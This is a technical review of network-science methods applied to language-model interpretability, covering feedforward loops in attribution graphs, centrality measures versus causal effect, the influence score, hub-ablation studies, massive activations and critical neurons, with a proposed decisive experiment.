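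The z-scores mostly grew as the networks became sparser, at least at first. Zahn and colleagues explain that a nearly full layer can be connected in only a few ways, so the real and random networks must be similar. The growth therefore doesn't show that pruning gradually uncovers the patterns a network needs.

The similarity of the 350 networks also cannot show that the patterns are specific to flight control, because the networks shared the same architecture, data and pruning procedure as well as the same task. Testing this would require changing only the task, or pruning weights at random, which Zahn and colleagues propose as a follow-up. They say that linking the patterns to what the networks do was beyond the scope of the study.

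### Linking a pattern to a function

The bacterial experiment is a good model for how to do this, although its result doesn't directly apply to transformers. A transformer computes each layer once per token, so nothing can build up during that computation the way a protein does in a cell. A filter for persistent signals would have to work across several tokens, through attention, which most attribution graphs hold fixed.

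The wiring alone doesn't determine what the loop could do within a single token. Suppose feature Z receives 0.6 directly from X and 0.7 through Y. If Z becomes active only above 1.0, it needs both paths. If it becomes active above 0.5, either path is enough and the other is a backup. The attribution graph has the same three edges in both cases. Kenney suggests that loops in the bomb graph check that "make" and "bomb" occur together before the model refuses, which would require something like the higher threshold.

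One can distinguish these cases by blocking the paths separately.

| Paths blocked | Z needs both paths | Either path is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | Z switches off | Z stays active |
| Through Y only | Z switches off | Z stays active |
| Both | Z switches off | Z switches off |

If blocking one path only weakens Z, the effects of the two paths probably just add up, and calling them a loop explains little. A useful control is to block edges of similar strength that connect the same layers but aren't part of any loop. If that does as much damage, the damage comes from the strength of the edges rather than the pattern.

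To support a general claim about feedforward loops, researchers should draw loops at random from many graphs, state in advance what each should do, and report how often the prediction holds, because a test on one well-chosen loop wouldn't be enough. Loops may also interact, so blocking a path in one may change what connected loops do. Gorochowski, Grierson and di Bernardo (2018), in *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles*, studied how feedforward loops connect to one another in natural and engineered networks. In Kenney's Dallas graph, one feature is the target of five feedforward loops.

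Lindsey and colleagues treat attribution graphs as sources of hypotheses to test by intervention, and the Dallas graph suggests one that would be easy to test. One of its loops runs from a "capital" feature in layer 14 to one in layer 16, both directly and through layer 15, and the direct edge is negative. Kenney thinks this edge suppresses a generic answer about capitals so that the model can answer "Austin". If so, blocking the edge should make the layer-16 feature more active and "Austin" less likely.

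## What does a centrality score assume about how signals travel?

Every centrality score assumes that signals move through the graph in a particular way, and its ranking can mislead if they don't. Betweenness, for example, counts only shortest paths. In a feedforward loop, X connects to Z both directly and through Y. The direct edge is the shortest path, so betweenness ignores the path through Y even if most of the signal takes it.

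Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and network flow*, sorted flows by the route they take and by what happens at each step. The route may have to be a shortest path, or it may wander and even repeat itself. At each step, the thing that flows either leaves the sender, or the sender keeps it and passes on copies, to one neighbour at a time or to all of them at once. Borgatti's simulations showed that the usual centrality formulas give wrong answers for flows they were not designed for, and the most common measures don't suit most of the flows that researchers care about.

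Bringmann, Elmer and colleagues (2019), in *What do centrality measures measure in psychological networks?*, illustrate this with three common measures: degree, betweenness and closeness. (Closeness is high if a node has short paths to all the others.)

| How things spread | Example | Measures that fit |
|---|---|---|
| They move on and leave the sender | a parcel | betweenness, closeness |
| The sender copies them to one neighbour at a time | HIV, gossip | none of the three |
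| The sender copies them to all neighbours at once | an email warning sent to all one's contacts | degree, closeness |

Real traffic often strays from the shortest path even when people try to follow it. Bockholt and Zweig (2021), in *A systematic evaluation of assumptions in centrality measures by empirical flow data*, used records of a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another in as few steps as possible. Players can get from "Train" to "Apple" in three clicks, but none of the five who tried did so. All five went through "Food", which is not on any shortest path. Bockholt and Zweig then replaced the assumptions behind betweenness and closeness with real traffic from four data sets. The overall rankings mostly changed little, but some individual nodes moved a long way, including some near the top. These shifts are a problem for claims about hubs, which concern individual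 nodes near the top.

### The flow in a transformer

When part of a transformer writes to the residual stream, every later part can read the whole signal, so signals spread by being copied to many parts at once. Signals also only move forwards, so no route can visit a node twice. Of the kinds of route Borgatti lists, this leaves only shortest paths and all paths to choose between, and signals in a transformer take all paths.

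PageRank doesn't model signals in a neural network well, because its random walker leaves each node by a single edge. A node with ten outgoing edges therefore passes a tenth of its score along each, whereas a feature that ten later features read doesn't have to divide its signal among them.

Betweenness fits attribution graphs even worse. Before pruning, these graphs have direct edges between very many pairs of features. If every node had an edge to every later node, every shortest path would be a single edge and every node would have a betweenness of zero. The betweenness scores in a pruned graph therefore depend heavily on which weak edges the researcher removed.

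Weights don't solve the problem. The usual method gives each edge the length 1/|weight|, so strong edges are short. Suppose one path from X to Z has two edges of weight 0.3, and another is a single edge of weight 0.14. Their lengths are about 6.7 and 7.1, so betweenness counts only the two-step path. But effects multiply along a path, so the two-step path has a strength of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is weaker than the single edge. A different formula for length could correct the order, but betweenness would still count one path and ignore the other. In *A measure of betweenness centrality*, Newman proposes a version based on random walks, which at least counts the longer paths.

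Borgatti's scheme also doesn't cover two properties of signals in transformers. The signals can be positive or negative, so they can cancel, and they pass through nonlinear steps, so halving a signal may reduce its effect by more than half or leave it unchanged.

### Adding up all the paths

Ameisen and colleagues use a score called influence, which counts every path, to decide which nodes of an attribution graph to keep.

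1. Replace each edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the weights of the edges into each node by their total, so that they add up to 1. The entry A(t,s) of the resulting matrix A is the share of node t's input that comes from node s.
3. Define the strength of a path as the product of its edges. The matrix A² then holds the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on.
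4. Add these up to get B = A + A² + A³ + …
5. Read off each node's total effect on the output logits, and average over the logits according to their probabilities.

There is a shortcut for step 4. The graph has no cycles, so there is a longest path. If it has L steps, all powers of A above L are zero. With I as the identity matrix,

(I − A)(I + A + A² + … + A^L) = I − A^(L+1) = I

The long sum in brackets is therefore the inverse of I − A, which gives

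B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

This is a form of Katz centrality, which dates from 1953. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025) gives the original definition as

c(i) = Σ_k Σ_j α^k (A^k)(i,j)

where k is the number of steps and α is a factor, usually below 1, that makes long paths count for less. The influence score sets α to 1 and counts only paths that end at the output. In a graph with cycles, α has to be small enough to stop the sum from growing forever. Without cycles the sum always ends, so any α works. Katz centrality is a generalisation of eigenvector centrality, but it gives a usable ranking in a transformer, where eigenvector centrality is zero for every node.

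In the earlier six-node example, the edges are A→B, A→C, A→D, A→F, B→E, C→E and E→F, all of equal weight. F gets half its input from A and half from E, so E has an influence of 0.5 on the output F. E gets half its input from B and half from C, so B and C have 0.25 each. D has no path to F, so it scores zero. A scores 0.5 directly and 0.25 through each of B and C, for a total of 1. PageRank ranked A last and tied D with B and C.

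A node's influence score is also the probability that a random walk passes through it. The walk starts at the output and steps backwards, choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its share. This is like PageRank with the arrows reversed and no random jumps. It divides up each node's input instead of its output, which suits a network whose nodes add up what they receive.

The paper's description is correct, but its pseudocode mistakenly multiplies B by the list of logit weights without first transposing B. With the paper's indexing, this adds up the paths that start at the logits, and since there are none, every node would score zero. The published graphs aren't empty, so the code that produced them is presumably correct, but anyone who copies the pseudocode needs to transpose B.

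*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a Katz sum to score the tokens in models that process both images and text. Its score for a token is (1 + In) × Out, where In is the total strength of the paths that reach the token from earlier ones, and Out is the total strength of the paths from it to the tokens under study. Any path in can continue along any path out, so the product in effect measures the total strength of all the paths that pass through the token or start there. Betweenness would measure much the same thing if it counted all paths instead of only the shortest ones.

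### When two paths cancel

The influence score ignores signs, so a node can score highly even if its effects cancel. Suppose we add a node G to the example that sends +1 to F. A sends +2 directly to F, and E, which gets all its input from A through B and C, sends −2. F then receives 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, the same as it would from G alone.

The absolute weights into F are 2, 2 and 1, so the shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A influences F by 0.4 directly and 0.4 through E. The table compares each node's influence with how F changes if we remove the node and everything else responds in proportion.

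| Node removed | Influence on F | F afterwards (1 before) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 |
| E | 0.4 | 3 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 |
| G | 0.2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

A has the highest influence, but removing it changes nothing. G has a quarter of A's influence, and without it F drops to zero.

We could keep the signs and divide by the net input instead. The shares into F would then be 2, −2 and 1, and A would correctly score 2 − 2 = 0. But this becomes unstable when the inputs nearly cancel. If G sent 0.01 instead of 1, the net input would be 0.01 and A's direct share would be 200. Alpha centrality, another relative of Katz centrality in *Zoo of Centralities*, allows a negative α to represent negative influence, but this would make every one-step path negative and every two-step path positive, so it doesn't help when each edge has its own sign.

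Even a signed score would be exact only if each node's output were proportional to its input. Suppose that E switches off unless it receives more than half its usual input. If we halve A's activity, E switches off, A sends +1 directly to F, and F rises to 2. If we remove A, F is 1, as it was at the start. No single score for A can describe both results, because halving A's activity changes F but removing A does not.

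Ignoring signs still makes sense for pruning. Pruning by net effect would remove A and leave E with no visible cause, although both are part of how the network reaches its answer. But having the highest influence doesn't make A the most important node for the output.

Cancellation doesn't seem to make the influence score useless in practice. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. A feature's influence predicted the effect on the model's output better than its direct edge to the output did, and both were better predictors than its activity. For pairs of features, the influence of one on the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the second changed when the first was ablated. Few pairs had high influence and no effect. Some of this agreement is uninformative, because the direct effects in the graph almost have to appear in such a test if attention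 is held fixed, but the test can also show whether effects over several steps appear.

### What the influence score can't include

Some features matter because they change where the model attends, and the influence score omits this effect because the graph holds attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Interventions showed that three "correct answer" features were crucial. They appear to work by directing attention, which a ranking by influence would not count.

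Error nodes, which represent what the transcoders failed to reconstruct, are a more general problem. They have no incoming edges, so the backward walk from the output can end at an error node instead of an input token. In one graph built with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers, 61% of the influence came from input tokens and the rest from error nodes. In a graph of the same prompt built with ordinary transcoders of the same total size, only 37% came from input tokens. Hanna and colleagues warn that graphs may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence comes from error nodes.

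The two kinds of transcoder can also give paths of different lengths. In two graphs of the same prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones. For a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders merged them all into features in layer 1. A feature in the middle of the seven-step path would have some betweenness, but it doesn't exist in the cross-layer graph. If the model builds up the signal in stages, the cross-layer graph is easier to read but less faithful.

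Long paths are also less reliable. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original model and its replacement in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A Katz factor α below 1 would give long paths less weight, though the analyst would have to choose its value.

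### Central nodes in simulated causal networks

Functional graphs have a more basic problem, because correlations don't show which node affects which. In *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, Dablander and Hinne (2019) tested how this affects centrality scores, using simulated networks whose causal structure they knew.

They generated random acyclic networks of 10 to 50 nodes, in which each node was a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. They drew 5,000 observations from each network and estimated an undirected graph from partial correlations, as psychologists usually do. Then they compared each node's centrality in that graph with its true causal effect, measured by how much the whole system changed when they cut the node's outgoing edges. They repeated this 500 times for each combination of size, density and type of network, including small-world and power-law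 networks.

The average rank correlation between centrality and causal effect was only 0.3 to 0.5. For most measures it fell as the networks became denser, and in networks of 30 or more nodes it became negative. In most cases, the most central node was no more likely than a random node to have the largest effect. The type of network made little difference.

Much of this comes from ignoring the direction of edges. Without direction, a node with ten causes and no effects has the same number of edges as a node with ten effects and no causes. Partial correlation also adds false edges between nodes that share an effect.

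Eigenvector centrality was an exception when edge weights averaged 0.3, and its performance rose steeply as the networks became denser. When the weights averaged zero, that steep rise disappeared, and the decline in the other measures was weaker, becoming pronounced only with 80 nodes. Dablander and Hinne consider an average of zero less realistic for the systems they have in mind. But positive and negative weights often roughly balance in neural networks, so the exception may not apply to them.

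*Dynamic importance of network nodes is poorly predicted by static structural features* reports a similar result from simulated interventions. These results are a reason not to treat the correlation hubs of Zheng and colleagues or of Deng and Jin as causes. They don't apply directly to attribution graphs, whose edges are directed and come from the model's own computation.

Bringmann and colleagues make a related argument against centrality in psychology, where researchers have hoped to treat a disorder by treating its most central symptom. In a network of three symptoms, one may have the highest degree, closeness and betweenness because the other two both cause it, in which case treating it would leave the other two unchanged. They also describe a study of criminal networks in which targeting the most central people failed to disrupt the network and sometimes strengthened it. Criminals with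 many contacts were the most exposed members rather than the most powerful.

Some of their other objections also apply to language models. Questionnaire items often overlap, and it makes little sense to call one of two near-identical items more central than the other. The same is true of near-duplicate features. In a study of social anxiety, how often patients reported a symptom was a better guide to its importance than its centrality. A centrality score for features should likewise be a better guide to importance than how often a feature fires or how active it is. The influence score is a better guide than activity, at least.

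Bringmann and colleagues suggest finding better centrality measures, using measures of importance made for the underlying statistical model, or giving up on centrality. The influence score is close to the second option because it follows from how features add up their inputs.

### Measuring the edges by intervention

If each edge records what happens when one intervenes on a node, even a simple score like strength has a causal meaning. Rocchetti (2025), in *Modeling Transformers as complex networks to analyze learning dynamics*, drew such graphs for Pythia-14M, a language model with six layers, at 143 points during its training. The nodes were mainly attention heads and MLP layers. Rocchetti set one node's output to zero, ran the model, and compared the output of each later node with its normal output. The weight of the edge from i to j is

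w(i,j) = 1 − S(i,j)

where S(i,j) is the cosine similarity between j's normal output and its output without i. The main results use only edges with a similarity below 0.7, and count the top 5% of nodes on each measure as hubs.

From about 10,000 training steps until almost the end, the token embeddings and the first MLP layer had the most outgoing edges. The set of nodes with the most incoming edges changed several times. A stable group of MLP layers near the middle had high betweenness, and other nodes joined them only at some points in training. Rocchetti concluded that the model was rerouting its information as it learned.

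The stable hubs are not surprising, because setting the embeddings to zero removes the model's direct information about which tokens are in the input, and an early layer has more later nodes to affect than a late one. A comparison with random graphs that keep the order of the layers would show how much that order leaves unexplained.

The betweenness results are harder to interpret, because these edges seem to include indirect effects. In a chain A→B→C, removing A changes B, which changes C, so the graph also gets an edge from A to C. The shortest path from A to C then skips B, and B has a betweenness of zero even though A affects C only through B. If the edge from A to C falls below the cut-off, the shortest path goes through B and its betweenness is above zero. A change in betweenness during training could therefore mean only that some indirect effects crossed the cut-off. Outgoing strength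 doesn't have this problem, because it is meant to measure a node's total effect on the others. But it misses changes in size, since an output that shrinks by half without changing direction still has a cosine similarity of 1 with the original.

All the graphs come from a single passage about the Dursleys, from the first Harry Potter novel, in which the model has to complete "Durs" with "ley". Rocchetti acknowledges this limit and notes that replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros might give different results. The study also doesn't test whether central nodes matter more for getting "ley" right, which would be easy to check by recording how the answer changes in the runs that produce the edges.

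*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) does compare a simple score with damage, in the much larger Pythia-6.9B. The score adds up how strongly each part of the model acts on all later attention heads and, separately, on all later MLP layers. To measure damage, the test removes the part's signal from the input of only the heads or only the MLP layers and records how much worse the model predicts text. Over 156 removals, the rank correlation between score and damage within a layer was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLP layers. The comparison is within a layer because a score could otherwise correlate with damage just by separating early layers from late ones. The score is a form of outgoing strength, so the result supports adding up direct effects but doesn't test betweenness or PageRank.

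Measured edges can still miss backups, which are parts that matter only when others fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for them by measuring how much more the output shifts when a part is ablated after the main parts have been removed. A part scores 0.8 if ablating it shifts the output by 0.1 normally and by 0.9 without the main parts. If ablating it shifts the output by 0.9 both times, it scores zero, because it is important but not a backup. In an ordinary intervention graph, a backup would have only weak edges, so any centrality score would rank it low.

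Backups also mean that removing more nodes doesn't always do more damage. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed progressively longer lists of nodes that a prediction seemed to depend on. For 11 to 28% of predictions, removing a short list could change the prediction while removing a longer one left it intact. A centrality ranking gives each node a fixed place, but here a node's effect depends on which others have already been removed.

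A stricter test would use a network whose circuit is known, such as a transformer compiled from a written program, or one trained with most of its weights at zero so that its circuits are small enough to read. One could then check whether the top-ranked nodes belong to the circuit more often than other nodes from the same layers. *Every Component Is a Lookup* does something similar for paths, comparing them with circuits that researchers had established by intervening on one path at a time. The test networks should include paths that cancel and parts that back each other up, because a compiled program may have neither, which would make the test too easy. They should also include induction heads, because the previous-token head acts on these through their keys, and a score from a graph with frozen attention would miss that step however well it added up the paths.

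## Does the damage from removing hubs show that connections matter?

Damage from removing hubs shows that the hubs matter, but not that their connections are the reason, because hubs usually differ from other nodes in more than their number of edges. Biologists argued over this for more than a decade after deleting yeast genes one at a time.

### Why hub proteins are often essential

A gene is essential if the cell can't live or reproduce without it. In 2001 Jeong and colleagues reported that yeast proteins with many interaction partners (hubs) were about three times as likely to be essential as proteins with few. They suggested that hubs are essential because they hold the network together. A later analysis, *Towards the identification of essential genes using targeted genome sequencing*, found that among the 5% of proteins with the most partners, 42% were essential, compared with about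 17% expected by chance.

In 2005 Coulomb and colleagues argued that much of this relationship came from biased data. Biologists study essential proteins more than others, so they find more of those proteins' partners. The relationship disappeared in data from two-hybrid screens, which test proteins across the whole genome in the same way. Others replied that two-hybrid data are too unreliable and incomplete to settle the matter, since missing edges can also hide a real relationship.

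He and Zhang (2006), in *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?*, accepted the relationship but explained it by chance. Suppose a few interactions are essential in themselves, so that losing either partner kills the cell. A protein with more interactions is then more likely to have one of these, wherever it sits in the network. If α is the share of interactions that are essential and β is the chance that a protein is essential for some other reason, a protein with k interactions is essential with probability

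P(k) = 1 − (1 − α)^k (1 − β)

To estimate α, He and Zhang counted the interactions between two essential proteins in a network of 7,356 interactions. They found 807, compared with an average of 592.6 when they rewired the network at random and kept every protein's degree. They attributed the whole excess to essential interactions, which puts α at about 3%. With their estimate of 12.6% for β, the probability that a protein is essential rises from about 15% with one interaction to 35% with ten. The formula matched the data well up to ten interactions. It also predicts that 12.6% of proteins with no interactions are essential, and the observed figure was 11.9% among 1,952 proteins with no known interactions.

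Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues (2008), in *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential*, tested both explanations on six maps of the yeast network. Removing essential proteins didn't break up the network more than removing other proteins of the same degree, as it should have if hubs were essential because they hold the network together. In one map, the largest connected piece kept 51.9% of the proteins after removal of the essential ones and 50.4% after removal of equally connected non-essential ones. Betweenness had no significant correlation with essentiality once they controlled for degree, which He and Zhang had also found.

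He and Zhang's model failed a different test. If essential interactions are scattered at random, then for two proteins that do not interact, whether one is essential should not depend on whether the other is. But among 1,849 non-interacting pairs with at least three partners in common, 1,135 were alike (both essential or both not), while the model predicted at most 945.

Zotenko and colleagues proposed that hubs are often essential because they belong to dense groups of proteins that work together on something the cell needs, such as building ribosomes. In groups rich in essential proteins, 76–85% of hubs were essential, depending on the map. Only 13–35% of other hubs were essential, which is close to the average for all proteins.

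Part of this gap arises because the researchers used essentiality to choose the groups. To measure that part, they moved the "essential" labels to random proteins with the same degrees and chose the groups again. In the map with the 1,849 pairs, the two figures were then 67% and 43%, a gap of 24 percentage points. With the real labels they were 80% and 26%, a gap of 54 points.

The link between degree and essentiality was clear in five of Zotenko's six maps, including one built entirely from large-scale experiments, so it can't be due only to biologists studying essential proteins more closely. It was weak in the sixth, a two-hybrid map with only 400 proteins. Song and Singh (2013), in *From Hub Proteins to Hub Modules*, found that a protein's interactions within its own complex or process predict essentiality better than its total number of interactions. Nobody disputed that deleting hub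 proteins often kills the cell, but the deletions could not show why, and Jeong's explanation, that hubs matter because of their place in the network as a whole, has not held up.

### Removing 1% of a layer

Zheng and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about language models in the January 2026 version of their study. They found nearly 40 units (entries of the hidden state) that were hubs in every text, and they also removed hubs from the middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models. In each model, they took the 1% of units with the highest degree (nine in the smallest model and 51 in the largest) and set them to zero at every token. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

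Removing the hubs lowered accuracy by amounts ranging from 45.4% in the smallest model to 69.8% in the largest. Removing random units lowered it by less than 1%. Removing the most active units lowered it by at least 20%, but in every model this was less than the drop from removing the hubs. Zheng and colleagues call this causal evidence that the models use their topology, "particularly their hub neurons". Removing the hubs also did the most damage when LLaVA, a model that processes images, had to count objects.

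The drop appears to grow with model size, which could mean that larger models rely more on their hubs. Zheng and colleagues don't say whether the drops are in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy, but readers can check this against the accuracies in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

| Model | Original accuracy | Reported drop | Accuracy left if the drop is in points | Accuracy left if the drop is relative | Relative drop that would leave exactly 25% |
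|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 47.5% | 45.4% | 2.1% | 25.9% | 47.4% |
| 1.5B | 60.9% | 57.5% | 3.4% | 25.9% | 58.9% |
| 3B | 65.6% | 61.6% | 4.0% | 25.2% | 61.9% |
| 7B | 74.2% | 66.6% | 7.6% | 24.8% | 66.3% |
| 14B | 79.7% | 69.8% | 9.9% | 24.1% | 68.6% |

If the drops are relative, all five models end up within one percentage point of 25%, the score for guessing. Such a close fit would be a remarkable coincidence if the drops were in points. One of the study's pruning results also fits relative drops better. The 1.5B model lost 11.73% and kept "over 51%" accuracy. Its original accuracy was 60.9%, so a relative loss would leave 53.8%, while a loss in points would leave 49.2%. The original accuracies are Qwen's own, measured with five worked examples in the prompt, so Zheng's may differ slightly.

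The trend with size is therefore almost certainly an artifact of the exam. Every model's score fell to the level of guessing, so the models that had scored higher lost more points. A score at that level also can't show how badly a model is damaged, since a model that has lost only the ability to answer such questions scores the same as one that produces gibberish. Removing fewer hubs, or measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text, would be more informative.

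The comparison with the most active units is better evidence that hubs matter, at least in the largest model. For that model, Zheng and colleagues report a relative difference of over 95.5% between removing the hubs and removing the most active units. If this means that removing the hubs caused nearly twice the drop, removing the most active units lowered accuracy by about 36% and left it at about 51%, well above guessing. So choosing units by degree did more damage than choosing them by activity. This doesn't show whether the damage came from the units' connections or from something else that gives them a high degree.

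Zheng and colleagues also pruned the units with the fewest connections, or lowest degree. The 1.5B model lost only 2.86% of its accuracy when they removed the lowest 10%, and it stayed above chance until they had removed half. With a quarter of the units removed, it scored 51%, compared with 30% for WANDA, an established pruning method. But they don't report the accuracy after removing a quarter at random, so it is unclear how much of the model's resilience comes from choosing units by degree.

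### A few extreme numbers

Language models contain a few units whose removal is known to do damage for a reason other than their connections. A massive activation is a value in the hidden state that is orders of magnitude larger than typical ones. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), these values are nearly constant and occur in the same few units of a given model, mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as punctuation. A unit with consistently unusual values is called an outlier dimension. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with first identifying such units, in GPT-2 in 2021.

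Massive activations seem to help attention heads do nothing when no earlier token is useful. A head's attention to earlier tokens has to add up to 1 even then, so many heads attend to the first token, called an attention sink, and copy little from it. Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that massive activations act as a fixed bias for this purpose. They hardly depend on the text, but a model can fail without them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes earlier work in which disturbing the weights linked to massive activations made performance collapse.

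Such units could easily become hubs in a correlation graph. Suppose that a text has n tokens and two units fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 1, except that their values at the first token are a and b. Their correlation is then about

r = ab / √((a² + n)(b² + n))

If two units both have a value of 100 at the first of 512 tokens, their correlation is 0.95, even though they are unrelated at the other 511 tokens. A unit with a first value of 100 also correlates at 0.39 with every unit whose first value is 10, while two units with first values of 10 correlate at only 0.16. Units with more extreme first values therefore have stronger edges to all the units that are also unusual at that token, which is another way for correlation to create hubs. Zheng and colleagues include the first token in their correlations, and their texts have 256 to 1,024 tokens.

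This would explain why so many hubs appear in every text, since massive activations stay in the same units. It might also explain why removing the units ranked highest by activity did less damage. In the example, the unit with one value of 100 has an average size of about 1.0 over the text, so it ranks below a unit that fluctuates twice as much as the others and has an average of 1.6. But if the first value were 1,000, the average would be about 2.75, and the unit would also rank high by activity.

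Massive activations may not explain everything. They occur in very few units, so most of the 40 or so constant hubs must be something else, perhaps units with moderately unusual first values. If the most active units in the 14B model included the ones with massive activations, losing those alone could not have reduced the model to guessing. Zheng and colleagues don't report how much the two sets overlap, or whether either includes known outlier dimensions.

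Outlier units may also do more than provide a bias. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which outliers in the last layer helped a model predict frequent tokens. The cause of massive activations is still under study. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists recent accounts in which MLP layers and normalisation interact to produce them, and the residual stream then carries them forward.

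### Zero is not a neutral value

Setting a unit to zero removes both its variation and its average. If a unit has mean μ and standard deviation σ, zeroing it changes its value by a mean square of

μ² + σ²

while replacing it with its mean changes it by only σ². For a unit that averages zero there is no difference. For a unit that averages 50 with a standard deviation of 1, the two figures are 2,501 and 1. Zeroing therefore disturbs this unit far more than a random one, even though its value hardly varies with the text and can't carry much information about it.

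Zeroing a large value also rescales the other units. Models such as Qwen2.5 divide the whole hidden state by its root mean square before each layer. If 895 entries have size 1 and one has size 100, the root mean square is 3.5. Zeroing the large entry lowers it to 1.0, so the next layer receives the other entries at 3.5 times their usual size. Some of the damage may come from this change of scale rather than from the loss of the unit.

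Replacing a unit's value with its mean is better than zeroing it, and Wang did this with the outputs of heads in the community described earlier. But a single mean over all positions doesn't work for massive activations at the first token. If a unit is 100 there and averages zero elsewhere, its mean over 512 tokens is about 0.2, so replacing every value with the mean removes the massive activation almost as completely as zeroing does. The replacement has to depend on position, for example by using the average first-token value at the first token.

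### Critical neurons without a graph

Two papers at 2026 machine-learning conferences found small sets of neurons whose removal disables a model, and neither used a graph. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, added noise to a model's input and ranked neurons by how much their activity changed. They then zeroed the top neuron, then the top two, and so on until perplexity had risen tenfold. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that were among the most active in their part of the network on each of four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and a problem in another language. They zeroed a growing share of the top-ranked neurons until the model collapsed, and named the resulting sets keystone neurons.

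| Study | How it ranks units | Units removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | degree in a correlation graph | about 9 to 51 | MMLU accuracy at the level of guessing |
| Qin and colleagues | response to noise in the input | 3 to 45 | perplexity between about 100 and 6 × 10²¹ |
| Ji and colleagues | activity on all four prompts | 22 to 11,483 | zero on four benchmarks |

These sets are as stable as Zheng's hubs. Qin and colleagues found the same neurons with any text of more than ten tokens, in several languages and after fine-tuning. When Ji and colleagues used different prompts of the same four kinds, the sets overlapped by 74–97%. So you don't need a graph to find a stable set of units whose removal does damage. A graph might still help, for example by predicting which of two equally active units matters more, but none of the three studies tested this.

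*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports a perplexity increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude, which occurred in Gemma-7B, where perplexity rose to about 6 × 10²¹. The abstract mentions a 72-billion-parameter model in the same sentence, but that model's perplexity rose from 10 to about 22,000, or three orders of magnitude. Gemma chooses among about 256,000 tokens, so giving them all equal probability would produce a perplexity of about 256,000. A perplexity far above that means the model is confidently predicting the wrong tokens, as one might expect if its internal values are badly out of scale.

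The share of neurons removed depends on what counts as a neuron, so "three neurons out of a billion" is less informative than it sounds. The rates in Qin's results imply that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 226 million neurons, while Ji and colleagues count 1.2 million in a model of the same design.

Qin and colleagues also report a sharp threshold and conclude that the critical neurons work as a group, because removing the first few had little effect. But they removed the neurons one after another in a fixed order, so their curves would look the same if only the last neuron mattered. Zeroing each neuron alone, and each set without its last member, would distinguish these cases.

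In both studies, the damaged models scored exactly zero even on multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns some points, presumably because they had stopped giving answers in a usable form. In Ji's results for Qwen3-8B, all four benchmark scores fell to zero, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 after the removal of random neurons. The model still predicted text almost as well as before, so it had kept some of its abilities. It may have lost something narrower, such as the ability to generate a long answer without going off course.

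Ji and colleagues used more controls than the other two studies. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, zeroing 90 keystone neurons reduced every benchmark score to zero. Removing the 90 neurons with the largest weights reduced MMLU accuracy only from 71% to 68%, and they had to remove about 144,000 random neurons to bring every score to zero. But they didn't include a control set with the same activity, which was the most important property to match because they chose keystone neurons by activity.

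They tested whether the neurons act as large constants by replacing each neuron's values with its average over a response, or with its value at the first generated token. Every score again fell to zero. This is the best evidence in the three studies that such units do more than supply a fixed value. However, the averages came from generated tokens. If the replacement also applied to the prompt, it would have erased any massive activation on the first token, just as zeroing does.

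Keystone neurons tend to vary little relative to their average, which fits the idea that they act as biases. But a small relative variation can be large in absolute terms. A neuron that averages 50 and varies by 10% has a standard deviation of 5, five times that of an ordinary neuron with a standard deviation of 1. Fixing such a neuron at its mean could do real damage by removing variation that matters.

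Ji and colleagues also fine-tuned only the keystone neurons. A Llama model's accuracy on a safety-classification test rose from 71% to 83%, compared with 76% when they trained every parameter. This test doesn't involve damaging the model, so it could show that the neurons are special in some other way. But they didn't train an equal number of random neurons for comparison, and training only a few parameters can help simply because it disturbs the rest of the model less.

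### An experiment that could decide

Removing Zheng's hubs could cause damage because of their connections, their size or the way they were removed. One experiment could separate these explanations with fairly little effort.

1. Define degree exactly, including whether it counts edges above a cut-off or adds up weights, and whether negative correlations count. Then draw the graph with and without the first token and other tokens with extreme values.
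2. For each hub, find units in the same layer that are not hubs but have a similar average size, variance and largest value. Use them to build at least 99 control sets.
3. Remove the hubs and each control set in three ways: by setting them to zero, by using the average value for each position, and by using the values from the same positions in an unrelated text.
4. Start with one or two units and increase the number gradually. Measure the loss on ordinary text as well as exam accuracy, so that the results don't all end up at the level of guessing.

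The three kinds of removal should give different results depending on what the hubs do.

| Replacement | If hubs supply a fixed value | If hubs carry information about the text |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | large damage | large damage |
| Average for the position | little damage | large damage |
| Values from another text | little damage | large damage |

Finding that hubs carry information would not show that degree matters, because units with few connections also carry information. To show that, removing the hubs would have to do more damage than removing nearly any of the control sets. With 99 control sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

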